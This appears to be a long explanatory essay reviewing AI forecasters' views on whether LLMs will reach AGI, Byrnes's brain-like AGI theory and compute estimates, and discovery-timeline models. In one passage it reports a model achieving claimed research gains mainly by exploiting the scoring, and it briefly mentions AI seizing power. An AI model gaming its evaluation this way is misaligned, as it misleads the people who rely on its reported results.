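His forecast about the GPT series is harder to grade. He expected GPT-5 to be a smaller step up from GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been from GPT-4, and expected the same of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. He had in mind models with vastly more pretraining, but OpenAI has since improved its models partly through RL, so comparing versions no longer shows what extra pretraining achieves. The forecast was wrong about the products themselves. Ruthenis still thinks GPT-6 was not much of an advance on GPT-5. He argues that people should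 judge the contribution of size by the abilities that have improved least, because the others also benefited from specialised training. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it leaves out most of the improvement that users noticed.

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, he was a little too optimistic about LLMs. He mostly expected them to beat it by the end of 2025, though he acknowledged that it might take years. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, and the best model at the time scored about 5% on it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

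Ruthenis's doubt about productivity has held up better. He called the rumours of tenfold gains for programmers greatly overstated. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates the speed-up of research engineering at AI companies at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and at about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. Both estimates predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, so they may be out of date. They also cover only engineering, and research as a whole probably sped up by less because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

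He was also suspicious of reports that AI systems had made discoveries on their own, and in March 2025 he criticized three such reports. In the first, most of the improvements came from the model exploiting the scoring. In the second, scientists had chosen a problem where they already knew there was something easy to find, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. The third was useless, with steps that amounted to telling the reader to invent a theory of everything. He expected later reports to have the same flaws.

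In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis accepted OpenAI's account for the sake of argument, assuming that the model had worked more or less autonomously and that OpenAI had not accidentally trained it on other researchers' data. If so, his forecast was wrong, at least for mathematics. He used to object that such results were fake or cherry-picked, and now objects that they contain no new ideas.

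Some of his economic forecasts will take longer to judge. He predicted that if companies laid off many workers because of AI, they would regret it and lose out to competitors who hadn't. In their February 2026 interview, Shapira asked Byrnes whether AI would take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years. Byrnes said he would bet against it, but without much confidence.

### The four scenarios of October 2025

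In October 2025 Ruthenis replaced his single baseline with four scenarios. He compared LLMs to sleepwalkers, saying they respond to a blend of similar problems from their training instead of the problem in front of them. His evidence was that simple failures persisted from one model to the next, such as wrong answers to a well-known riddle with one detail changed. A person solves such a riddle in a minute or two, so it should have been among the first problems models solved as METR's time horizon lengthened.

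He gave a 5% chance that LLMs were already generally intelligent and on a smooth path to superintelligence. He put 10% on a sudden awakening, in which a larger model would stop making this kind of mistake, and another 5% on a strange outcome in which LLMs never woke up but still automated their own improvement and became extremely capable and perhaps lethal. The remaining 80% was on LLMs either failing to automate even LLM research or automating it with disappointing results. In March he had forecast that the first three possibilities would disappear, but he still gave them 20% in total.

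Ruthenis also said that, on balance, he would bet against LLMs automating LLM research at all. By September 2026 he had reversed that view. He now thinks it is clear that the current paradigm can become superhuman, without any obvious limit, at hacking, "workmanlike" mathematics and the kind of deep-learning research people do today. He thinks this research ability is probably enough to start a loop in which LLMs improve LLMs. He also thinks the economic effects could be as large as those of the industrial revolution.

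Yet he could change his mind about whether AI research can be automated, one of the most important questions in the field, and still keep his 80%, because that figure already included the case where LLMs improve themselves and the result disappoints. Probabilities alone may not show such a change, which is a good reason to look also at what a forecaster expects to happen.

He still expects disappointment because he thinks the loop would only get LLMs to the same place sooner. On his account, progress has four sources. Larger models are better at nearly everything, but companies can't enlarge them much faster than they already do. He thinks new algorithms have contributed little. Improving the data means paying skilled people to produce it. RL doesn't depend on people in this way, but it works only where a computer can check the answer. He therefore expects faster research to help most in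 fields like programming, and he doubts that the skill would carry over to other fields.

Some readers replied that the loop wouldn't stay inside the current paradigm, because companies would use it to work on what LLMs lack, such as continual learning. Another reader thought a large conceptual discovery might just be a long chain of small ones. On this view, LLMs already make small discoveries as fast as they produce text, but those discoveries don't get into the weights until the next model, so shortening that wait would be enough to produce large ones.

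Ruthenis has made a concession that helps these critics. When a reader asked whether a current model could have discovered the transformer, he said it would depend on the starting point, but that LLMs were ultimately capable of a jump like the one from recurrent neural networks, the older type of language model, to transformers. That jump made today's AI possible. If LLMs can make a jump like that, anyone who thinks they couldn't make the next one needs to explain why, and saying that the next one is more novel is not enough.

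Byrnes concedes much less. He has said that LLMs will always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new paradigm, and that they will help with it the way GitHub and other software tools do. The two men still agree that LLMs themselves won't become AGI, but they now disagree about whether LLMs could invent it.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth's view has changed the most. In 2025, after LLMs performed impressively at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he still suspected that much of their recent progress was an illusion. He thought companies were overfitting to benchmarks, some of which might have leaked into the training data. He trusted METR's measurements and expected them to expose this before the time horizon reached eight hours.

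By late 2025 he thought his model of LLMs was not holding up very well. He had underestimated how far reasoning models could go and had not expected the techniques that worked for predicting text to work for RL too. He wondered whether his expertise in ideal agents helped much with this kind of forecast. He also suspected that optimism had kept him from seeing the AI companies as competent adversaries who could overcome the obstacles he was counting on.

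Then he lost a bet over METR's measurements when the score for Opus 4.6 came out. He had expected to lose by then, but the score still surprised him. He now thinks it more likely than not that AGI is very close, and he has turned to research that could be useful sooner. So he no longer fits well in a group with Byrnes. But he hasn't completely reversed his position. Some of his narrower predictions held up, including that developers would struggle to get models to reason in internal activations instead of words. Late in 2025 he also pointed out that LLMs had produced no very convincing original insights, and allowed that his earlier, more sceptical view might turn out to be right.

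Another commenter reached a similar conclusion while arguing with Byrnes about imitation learning. This person claimed to have been one of the most prolific advocates of the view that learning within the context window would never be enough, and still held it. But the commenter said that drawing naive conclusions from it had "overall harmed my predictive performance", and now weakly preferred to bet on a simple fix. Occasional extra training, or distilling a model's own reasoning into its weights, might be enough for continual learning.

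A sceptic can be right that today's LLMs lack something important and still make bad forecasts, because companies with a lot of money are looking for a way to add it. Neither Ruthenis nor Byrnes has dealt with this as fully as Wyeth has. Ruthenis came close in 2025, when he argued that if LLMs had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the crude agents people built around them in early 2023 would have brought them out. The coding agents of late 2025 suggest that three more years of training could bring out much that those early agents could not.

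### Has Byrnes changed his mind?

Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" but stood by the rest of his case. In the February interview, though, he said that if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can now do. He hadn't yet installed a coding agent himself, but he believed the reports of people who had.

In a reply to Ruthenis, he wrote that he suspects he wouldn't have done very well if he had tried in 2021 to predict how far LLMs would get in mathematics and hacking. He finds it hard to turn his theory of what LLMs lack into a list of things they will never do.

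He thinks coding agents have succeeded because AI companies have worked especially hard on programming, and he warns against assuming that the same effort would work everywhere. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Wyeth's remark in late 2025 that agents were not very useful outside coding. But it is less reassuring than it first seems, because the companies can choose what to work on next. Byrnes notes that they are not specifically training models in the skills needed to seize power, and hopes that this will make the models worse at them.

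### Mathematics without new concepts

Both men now base their doubt mainly on one observation, that LLM mathematics is "conceptually stale", as Ruthenis puts it. He includes the Navier–Stokes result. He thinks the models use known methods and known pieces to build counterexamples and similar constructions that are extremely laborious to get right. No human had managed the Navier–Stokes result, even with a large prize on offer, but he thinks mathematicians learn little from it beyond the answer. He has seen nothing comparable to move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a move that professional players found baffling at first and then admired.

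Byrnes has a more usable version of the distinction. A mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field has to struggle through it slowly, like the student with the linear algebra textbook. Other mathematicians have to struggle in the same way to understand the best human work. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he wrote that mathematicians who study an LLM's result learn something new only in the sense that he learns something new when a stranger tells him their name. If they know the background, they can quickly follow the argument using concepts they already have.

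He was thinking mainly of an LLM result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in a plane. He granted that the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials, was a less clear case. The developers had not released the model's reasoning, as far as he knew, and mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had found the answer.

A reader objected that mathematical discoveries often consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true of small enough steps, but that over about 200 years mathematicians went from having no number theory to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. He sees nothing in LLMs that would add up to that. This is a demanding comparison, since no single mathematician did it either, and LLMs have been producing research mathematics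 for only a very short time.

Ruthenis points out that new concepts can be small, and that people come up with small ones all the time. If LLMs were simply moving from easy work to hard work, he would expect a few small insights from them before a result as big as Navier–Stokes. He takes the absence of such insights as a hint that conceptual work is a different kind of task, one at which LLMs may be persistently bad.

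He himself raises the objection that an LLM rewarded for correct proofs and given enough computing power should eventually solve a well-defined problem, even one that requires a new concept. He replies that a program generating random proofs would also succeed eventually, so the test is whether the method succeeds in a feasible amount of time.

The strength of the argument from absence depends on who decides what counts as an insight. One reader recalled mathematicians crediting AI proofs of some of Paul Erdős's problems with small conceptual insights, but had no example at hand. Ruthenis concedes that "stale" and "novel" are probably not the right categories, though he thinks they point at something real. There is also a selection effect, because AI companies like to announce solutions to famous problems, which other people can check, and there are no prizes for helpful new definitions.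 Ruthenis replies that people who try to do original conceptual work with LLMs, inside and outside mathematics, report that the models are inept at it. Byrnes asked not to be counted among them, since he has never seriously tried to use one as a research partner.

### Can anyone test what remains?

The list of things LLMs supposedly can't do has become shorter and more abstract since March 2025. In March it included reliable work in complex code, and in October 2025 Ruthenis's own list included automating LLM research. The remaining item is open-ended building of new concepts, which neither he nor Byrnes has defined precisely. Ruthenis admitted that October that he couldn't define "innovation".

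In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, an LLM completing Pokémon in a single attempt came up as one thing that would change Ruthenis's mind. A reader pointed out in 2026 that successive Claude models had become better at the game, apparently without specific training on it. Ruthenis guessed that the skill had carried over from training on other computer tasks, and perhaps on other games. He added that Pokémon is easier than it looks, because its subtasks are fixed and the game keeps a player from going backwards or wandering off. That may well be true, but he realized it only after the models had improved.

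His defenders reasonably answer that people have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. Chess once seemed to, until a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion. So an LLM can pass a test that sceptics proposed without being close to AGI, and the sceptics can learn that they chose a bad test. But they could give the same answer after every test an LLM passes, until AGI arrives. One defender accepted that people may therefore be unable to tell that AGI is imminent until it has nearly arrived.

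In 2025 a reader challenged sceptics to design benchmarks that LLMs wouldn't saturate within a year or so. Another replied that benchmarks favour tasks with quick, checkable answers, which LLMs are good at. He suggested having models play unfamiliar games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelancing sites, or enrol at a remote university and try to graduate. A researcher at METR said he would very much like to measure the first two, but that the third would be much harder because a degree takes years.

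Byrnes and Ruthenis differ on how much it would take to prove them wrong. Ruthenis relies on the claim that LLMs have not produced even a small conceptual insight, so a few clear examples would damage his case. Byrnes already allows for such examples. In the February interview he said that an LLM with all the necessary background might come up with schemes, the concept mathematicians used to rebuild algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. He doubts that it could then keep building on the new concept for months.

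Byrnes's version is harder to refute, and news about the next model is less likely to undermine it. He has never published a full case that LLMs can't become superintelligent, and he doesn't plan to. His favorite examples, such as founding a billion-dollar company, are so extreme that he thinks they may be harder than killing everyone.

In the interview, he offered a smaller prediction, guessing that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language with an unusual design, and put none of it online, he would be better at using it than Claude Code. This could be tested with an existing model and a programmer willing to spend the year, without removing a whole subject from a model's training data.

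Another reader in the 2026 discussion argued that new models plan better mostly because companies drill them on subjects the companies care about and because the models follow long instructions better. He expects Fable or Astra to do little better than GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a short task in a neglected subject, and anyone could check this sooner than the previous claim.

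## What would the new kind of AI be?

Byrnes has the most definite answer of the five, brain-like AGI. He describes it in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he wrote that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning (RL) that nobody has invented yet. A model-based system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to compare plans before it acts. Simple model-based systems already exist, such as DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games using a model it learned itself.

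### One part learns and another steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as the part that develops a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

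Suppose a hungry man thinks of walking to a bakery. His learning subsystem predicts the walk and the bread, and estimates from earlier meals how rewarding the trip would be. The idea appeals to him, so he goes. If the bakery has closed, he gets no reward, and he changes both his picture of the street and his estimate of how rewarding the trip is. He keeps learning this way all his life.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write a reward function to do the steering subsystem's job, and the goals the AI developed would depend heavily on that function.

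Byrnes thinks the learning subsystem "learns from scratch". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he explains that it starts out useless to the animal, like a neural network with random weights, and becomes useful only through experience. Genes still determine the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. The steering subsystem works from birth. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

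He also thinks every region of the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, with different inputs and settings. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells and some of it has three, but anatomists find gradual transitions between the two kinds, which would be odd if they ran unrelated algorithms. If he is right, the cortex almost has to learn from scratch, because it is hard to see how such similar tissue could otherwise handle both vision and language.

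Byrnes also bases an argument on the brain's fine wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many different ways. The whole genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. That is under 0.2 bits per granule cell, so genes can't specify each cell's connections. He thinks the connections are random at small scales, in which case the rest of the brain has to learn what the granule cells' signals mean.

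Many researchers disagree with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that evolution built specialised modules into it. Studies of newborns could help settle the question, but they are hard to interpret. For example, psychologists have argued for decades about whether a newborn who sticks out her tongue is copying an adult, since flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch and finding that this led to satisfying explanations. That gives other people little reason to agree, because a wrong theory can also be satisfying.

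### The case for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack. His first reason is that the human genome is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes to specify the entire body. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The genome is far too small to hold a trained model of that size, but it can hold instructions for growing something that learns.

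His second reason is that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the savannah. Third, all 8 billion people have basically the same brain design, and it serves every profession. Someone learning to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without a research project to adapt the human brain to the robot. Economists expect people to adapt AI to each job, and many LLM researchers expect future AIs to do it. Byrnes thinks this work won't be needed, because an AGI will figure out a new job by itself, as a person does.

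The genome limits how long the description of the brain can be, but a short description can still be hard to find. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, which took many years of research to develop. The comparison with chimpanzees can also support the other side. Another reader suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, and that evolution then added ways to supply a bigger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer. If enlarging an old design produced human intelligence, enlarging an LLM might produce something similar.

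### How much computing would it need?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumed that researchers had had three years to improve the algorithm after it became widely known, so the first version might need much more computing power.

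He used the brain's own computing as an upper limit. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Byrnes thinks each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second on average, and he counts one arithmetic operation per signal:

10^14 × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second

The RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes took this method from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to 10^15 signals a second and up to 100 operations per signal. Carlsmith's highest figure is 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's. Byrnes chose lower numbers partly because an AGI wouldn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes would cut the brain's figure by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, so he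 considers 10^14 very cautious, but he admits he gives no justification for the 100.

For training, he takes the brain as his guide again. Someone needs about 20 years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, to grow into a competent engineer:

10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations

OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, which is about 300 times as many. Byrnes's own figure in *Foom & Doom 1* is 1,000 times less than the LLMs of 2022 used, or 2 × 10^22 operations. That corresponds to a brain doing about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, which is within his range.

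Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations doesn't fit a single gaming card very well. He says that training on one consumer card might take many months, but an RTX 4090 at full speed would need more than seven years to do that many operations. To finish within a year, training would have to take fewer than about 3 × 10^21 operations. But he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At 10^15 operations per second each, ten chips would need a little over three weeks, which is close to his estimate.

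The table shows what happens if the brain does more computing than he thinks. The last column uses one reader's 2025 estimate that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 20 years | Compared with GPT-4's training | RTX 4090s needed to run it at human speed | Cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper limit) | 6 × 10^22 | 300 times less | about 1 | $40,000 |
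| 10^15 (10 times higher) | 6 × 10^23 | 30 times less | 12 | $400,000 |
| 10^16 (100 times higher) | 6 × 10^24 | 3 times less | 120 | $4 million |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith's highest figure) | 6 × 10^25 | 3 times more | 1,200 | $40 million |

If Byrnes's estimate is 100 times too low, nobody will train or run a brain-like AGI on a gaming PC, but a start-up could still pay for a training run. The real costs would be higher because developers would need many runs and chips rarely reach their full rated speed. The cost estimate also assumes that the algorithm learns as much from each operation as a brain does, which its first versions might not.

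Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of the brain's computing power, objected that graphics cards are bad at imitating a brain. They reach their rated speed only when multiplying large blocks of numbers, but most possible connections between neurons don't exist. He estimated that running a brain model this way would take about 10^17 operations per second. He also argued that the real limit would be how fast a card can fetch numbers from memory, so a single brain would need about 100 RTX 4090s.

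Byrnes answered that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, despite its 100 trillion synapses, and that an RTX 4090 could read through all of it 100 times a second. He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes didn't think this changed his conclusion much, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it couldn't hold the contents of a brain that stored close to 100.

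Cannell's deeper objection was that the brain uses so many synapses because spreading information across them saves computing, so compressing it would take more computing. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He estimated that the parts of the cortex that handle language and concepts do about 3 × 10^12 operations in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take, about ten times as many as GPT-3 needs to process and learn from one token. So he sees no sign that the brain's way of storing information saves computing. Cannell replied that the two figures are about the same given how uncertain they are, and that the brain learns language from far less data.

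### Why has nobody found it already?

Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely go undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly. He names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These are weak comparisons, because nobody had spent billions of dollars trying to put wheels on suitcases. A better one is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. By his account, researchers were confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. His main reply is that the cortex proves an undiscovered method exists. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what its layers do.

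Another reader's explanation is that researchers have only recently had enough computing power for training runs that match a human lifetime. The lower Byrnes's estimate is, the weaker this explanation becomes. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer could do 10^15 operations per second, enough to complete his estimated 2 × 10^22 operations in under eight months. So if his estimate is right, researchers have lacked the idea much more than the hardware, and finding it could take a long time. One reader found this reassuring, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm.

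Byrnes disagrees with people who think the brain is so complicated that reverse-engineering it will take centuries. He argues that researchers need only the learning algorithm, which is much simpler than what it learns, just as the code that trains a neural network is much simpler than the finished network. He can't see how a very complicated mechanism that evolved for life on the savannah could have invented quantum mechanics, but he can imagine a general learner doing it. He accepts that some details are intricate, such as the 180 areas that neuroscientists distinguish in the cortex. But he thinks researchers could copy many of these details from the neuroscience literature, and that others are unnecessary, since some people hold down jobs without a cerebellum. In *Two subsystems*, the third post in the series, he extends the argument to the steering subsystem and concludes that people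 could plausibly reverse-engineer both within a decade or two.

One critic suggested that, because evolution works by small improvements, the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each useful by itself. Researchers might then find a few, build a weak AGI, and still have a lot of work to do. Byrnes doesn't deny that there may be many innovations, but he thinks an AI with only some of them would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would count it as a step towards AGI. His answer depends on the innovations being much less useful separately than together, which he hasn't shown.

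Another reader made the opposite objection, that there may be little left to find. He quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that several alternatives to the transformer now perform about as well, but not much better, which suggests they all face the same limit. Byrnes thinks the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

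Some people also expect LLM agents to discover the new method before humans do. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to make this or any other paradigm-changing discovery, but he isn't sure that whether they do matters. He thinks that AI before the discovery is the lesser problem and that most safety researchers are already working on it.

### Do people really learn so much more efficiently?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, published in June 2026, argues that brains need far less data than deep learning systems mainly because the usual comparisons are unfair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data. Many people take comparisons like this as evidence that brains use a far better algorithm, but the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects, roads and people behave. The paper cites an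 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues hid the visual clues in a simple platform game, such as which objects were ladders. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one.

The brain's size would explain some of its remaining advantage in learning from little data, because larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The brain probably also learns from imagined experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that does this, beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, although it did badly at games that require long exploration. But larger networks and more imagined practice both use extra computing to save data. The post concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computing than the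 best consumer card can supply, though a finished one might run on such a card.

Byrnes replied that he based his estimate mainly on the brain's computing, and only secondarily on learning from little data. He added that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, so an enormous stream of sensory data can't be the main source of human ability. He said a fairer version of the driving comparison is that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing.

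The post weakens a popular argument for an undiscovered method, but Byrnes doesn't rely on that argument much. The post's factor of 1,000 and his own estimate are both judgements. His disagreements with the post and with Cannell both depend on whether an AI would need something like the brain's 100 trillion synapses to learn as well as a person. Byrnes conceded that the brain could in theory be like an LLM with 100 trillion weights, and that this would explain both why AGI doesn't exist yet and why people learn from so little data. He rejects this account largely for neuroscience reasons that he preferred not to go into.

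### What the others expect

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI is very likely, but in a talk for *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* he said that his work might not be so useful if AGI isn't a form of model-based RL. The other four don't share his confidence in a particular design. Ruthenis allows that the missing approach may be only a slight change to the LLM architecture. If so, the resulting AI might still need a data centre, and Byrnes's estimate from the brain would have little bearing on it.

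The genome's 750 megabytes leave room for many ideas, so its size doesn't count against Benson-Tilsen's view that many are missing. Wyeth and Wentworth both study theories that would apply to many kinds of AI. The ideal learner in Wyeth's field is AIXI, which nobody could build. If Wentworth is right that different minds settle on many of the same concepts, people may be able to learn something about how an AGI would understand the world before they know how the AGI works.

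Several of Byrnes's critics expect LLMs to be part of the first AGI. One argued that developers would combine an early, weak version of the new method with an LLM, or train it partly by imitation, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hold the new method back. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means. Byrnes thinks she would understand less if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob said. He also thinks that the cortex is the important part of the brain and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other learning methods, so there would be little to add to an LLM piece by piece.

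The history of Go programs partly supports both sides. AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself, so developers did combine the two methods first. But its successors, including AlphaZero, became much stronger without any human games.

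## When do they expect it?

In June 2025 Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. Judging by how far researchers had come, he doubted it would take less than five years, but he didn't rule that out. Late in 2025 he told a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum that his median guess for AGI was somewhat later than 2032. In Shapira's February 2026 interview he described AGI only as something he keeps saying will happen someday.

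People in AI safety call this a long timeline, because many of their colleagues expect AGI by about 2030. "Long" often means the 2030s or 2040s, well within the lifetime of most people alive today. Ruthenis wrote in March 2025 that somebody would probably find a different approach in the 2030s, though it could happen tomorrow. Wentworth shares the doubt about LLMs, but that alone doesn't imply a date.

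Benson-Tilsen gives the lowest near-term estimates. In his 2025 dialogue with Demski, he put the chance that the AI companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and in the comments he said his usual figure was around 1% or 0.5%. In another online exchange, he mentioned a 5% chance of human extinction within ten years. He thinks even a 0.1% chance would be reason enough to ban the work.

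Wyeth has revised his forecast the most. Commenting on the dialogue in 2025, he wrote that he saw no reason to expect anyone to discover the brain's algorithm within five years, unless LLMs had already taken off. He also said that if LLMs could reliably complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours, he would put at least 75% on AGI coming soon. Less than a year later, METR scored Claude Opus 4.6 in that range, though on tidier tasks than he had in mind, and he moved most of the way toward that estimate. He shortened his forecast because LLMs improved, and gave no sign of thinking that a rival method was any closer.

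### Forecasting a discovery

Someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI can extend a line on a chart. Byrnes can't, because nobody can measure how close researchers are to an idea they don't have. A forecaster in his position needs two guesses: the chance each year that somebody finds the idea, and the time it takes to turn the idea into a working AGI. If the yearly chance is h and development takes d years, the chance of AGI within t years is:

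1 − (1 − h)^(t − d)

Suppose the chance of someone finding the missing idea is 4% a year, and development then takes three years. AGI within ten years would require finding the idea within seven, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.96^7, or about 25%. The chance of a discovery reaches 50% after 17 years, so the median date for AGI is 20 years away, in 2046. The table shows the results for other guesses.

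| Yearly chance of discovery | Years of development | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Median wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 13% | 37 years |
| 4% | 1 | 31% | 18 years |
| 4% | 3 | 25% | 20 years |
| 4% | 7 | 12% | 24 years |
| 8% | 3 | 44% | 11 years |

An extra year of development delays the median by one year, whereas halving the yearly chance of the discovery roughly doubles the wait for it. So the median depends mostly on the yearly chance, for which there is hardly any evidence.

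A yearly chance of 4% barely fits Byrnes's forecast. Assuming three years of development, it gives an 8% chance of AGI within five years, a 51% chance in the following twenty, and a 41% chance of a longer wait. A yearly chance of 10% gives a 71% chance of AGI in his window of five to 25 years and a median wait of just under ten years. Counting from June 2025, that median falls in early 2035, which is consistent with his remark about 2032.

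Timelines also depend on how many ideas are missing. If AGI needs one idea and the yearly chance of finding it is 10%, researchers have a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. If it needs three such ideas and researchers can only look for them one at a time, the chance of finding all three falls to 7% and the median wait grows from about 7 years to 27. If they can look for all three at once, the chance is 28% and the median is 15 years. Byrnes expects one main discovery and Benson-Tilsen expects several, so they could agree about how hard each idea is to find and still give very different odds of AGI within ten years.

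The simple formula also assumes a constant yearly chance of discovery, so the median is still just as far away after ten years of failure. A sensible forecaster would instead lower her estimate of that chance. Suppose she starts out thinking the yearly chance is equally likely to be 8% or 1%, which averages 4.5%. After ten years without a discovery, she should think the 1% figure is 68% likely, and her average drops to about 3.3%.

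### The dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Benson-Tilsen compared a forecast with a constant 10% chance of AGI each year to drawing from an urn every year. He noticed that Demski instead gave a 50% to 60% chance of AGI by about 2030 and a much lower chance per year after that. Benson-Tilsen could have understood a 15% chance by then, but he wanted to know what Demski saw in current AI that justified better than even odds.

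Demski said that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from text that humans wrote, so human level is where one would expect them to slow down. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

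Demski then proposed a higher ceiling, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining what people already know. An AI that reached it would answer questions better than any expert and might already be dangerous. He thought models could go further by induction, and cited an experiment in which a model that had seen only a hidden function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a label to something it already has. Demski worried that Benson-Tilsen would define creativity as whatever AI couldn't do yet.

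They also disagreed about whether LLMs inherently need far more data than people do. Demski used to think so, but changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked why this mattered, since GPT-2 is far worse than a person. Demski answered that under his old view even this should have been impossible, and that the researchers had small budgets. The result removes one argument that LLMs are fundamentally limited, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would scale to an adult's abilities.

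Someone at their live debate compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each LLM weakness that anyone named, but there would always be others nobody had thought of. He replied that AI companies can keep trying until they succeed, unlike safety researchers, who may get only one chance with a superintelligence. This is a good argument that companies will succeed eventually, but it doesn't show that they will by 2030, which was the disputed claim.

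Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that a forecaster should spread her probability over a long period, since nobody has strong evidence that people already have most of the necessary ideas. He compared the hope that today's methods already contain those ideas to expecting a pile of steel to be a bridge. Demski pointed out that a bridge becomes much more likely when people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but said that to predict completion within a few years, a forecaster would want to have seen a proof of concept for the core parts.

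Demski compared progress to water rising quickly behind a dam of unknown height. Benson-Tilsen answered that the recent rise came from another dam upstream, which stood for the use of human-written text and was now fully open. He also compared progress to doubling the number of horses pulling a carriage, from one to two to four to eight. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but engineers needed ideas other than adding horses.

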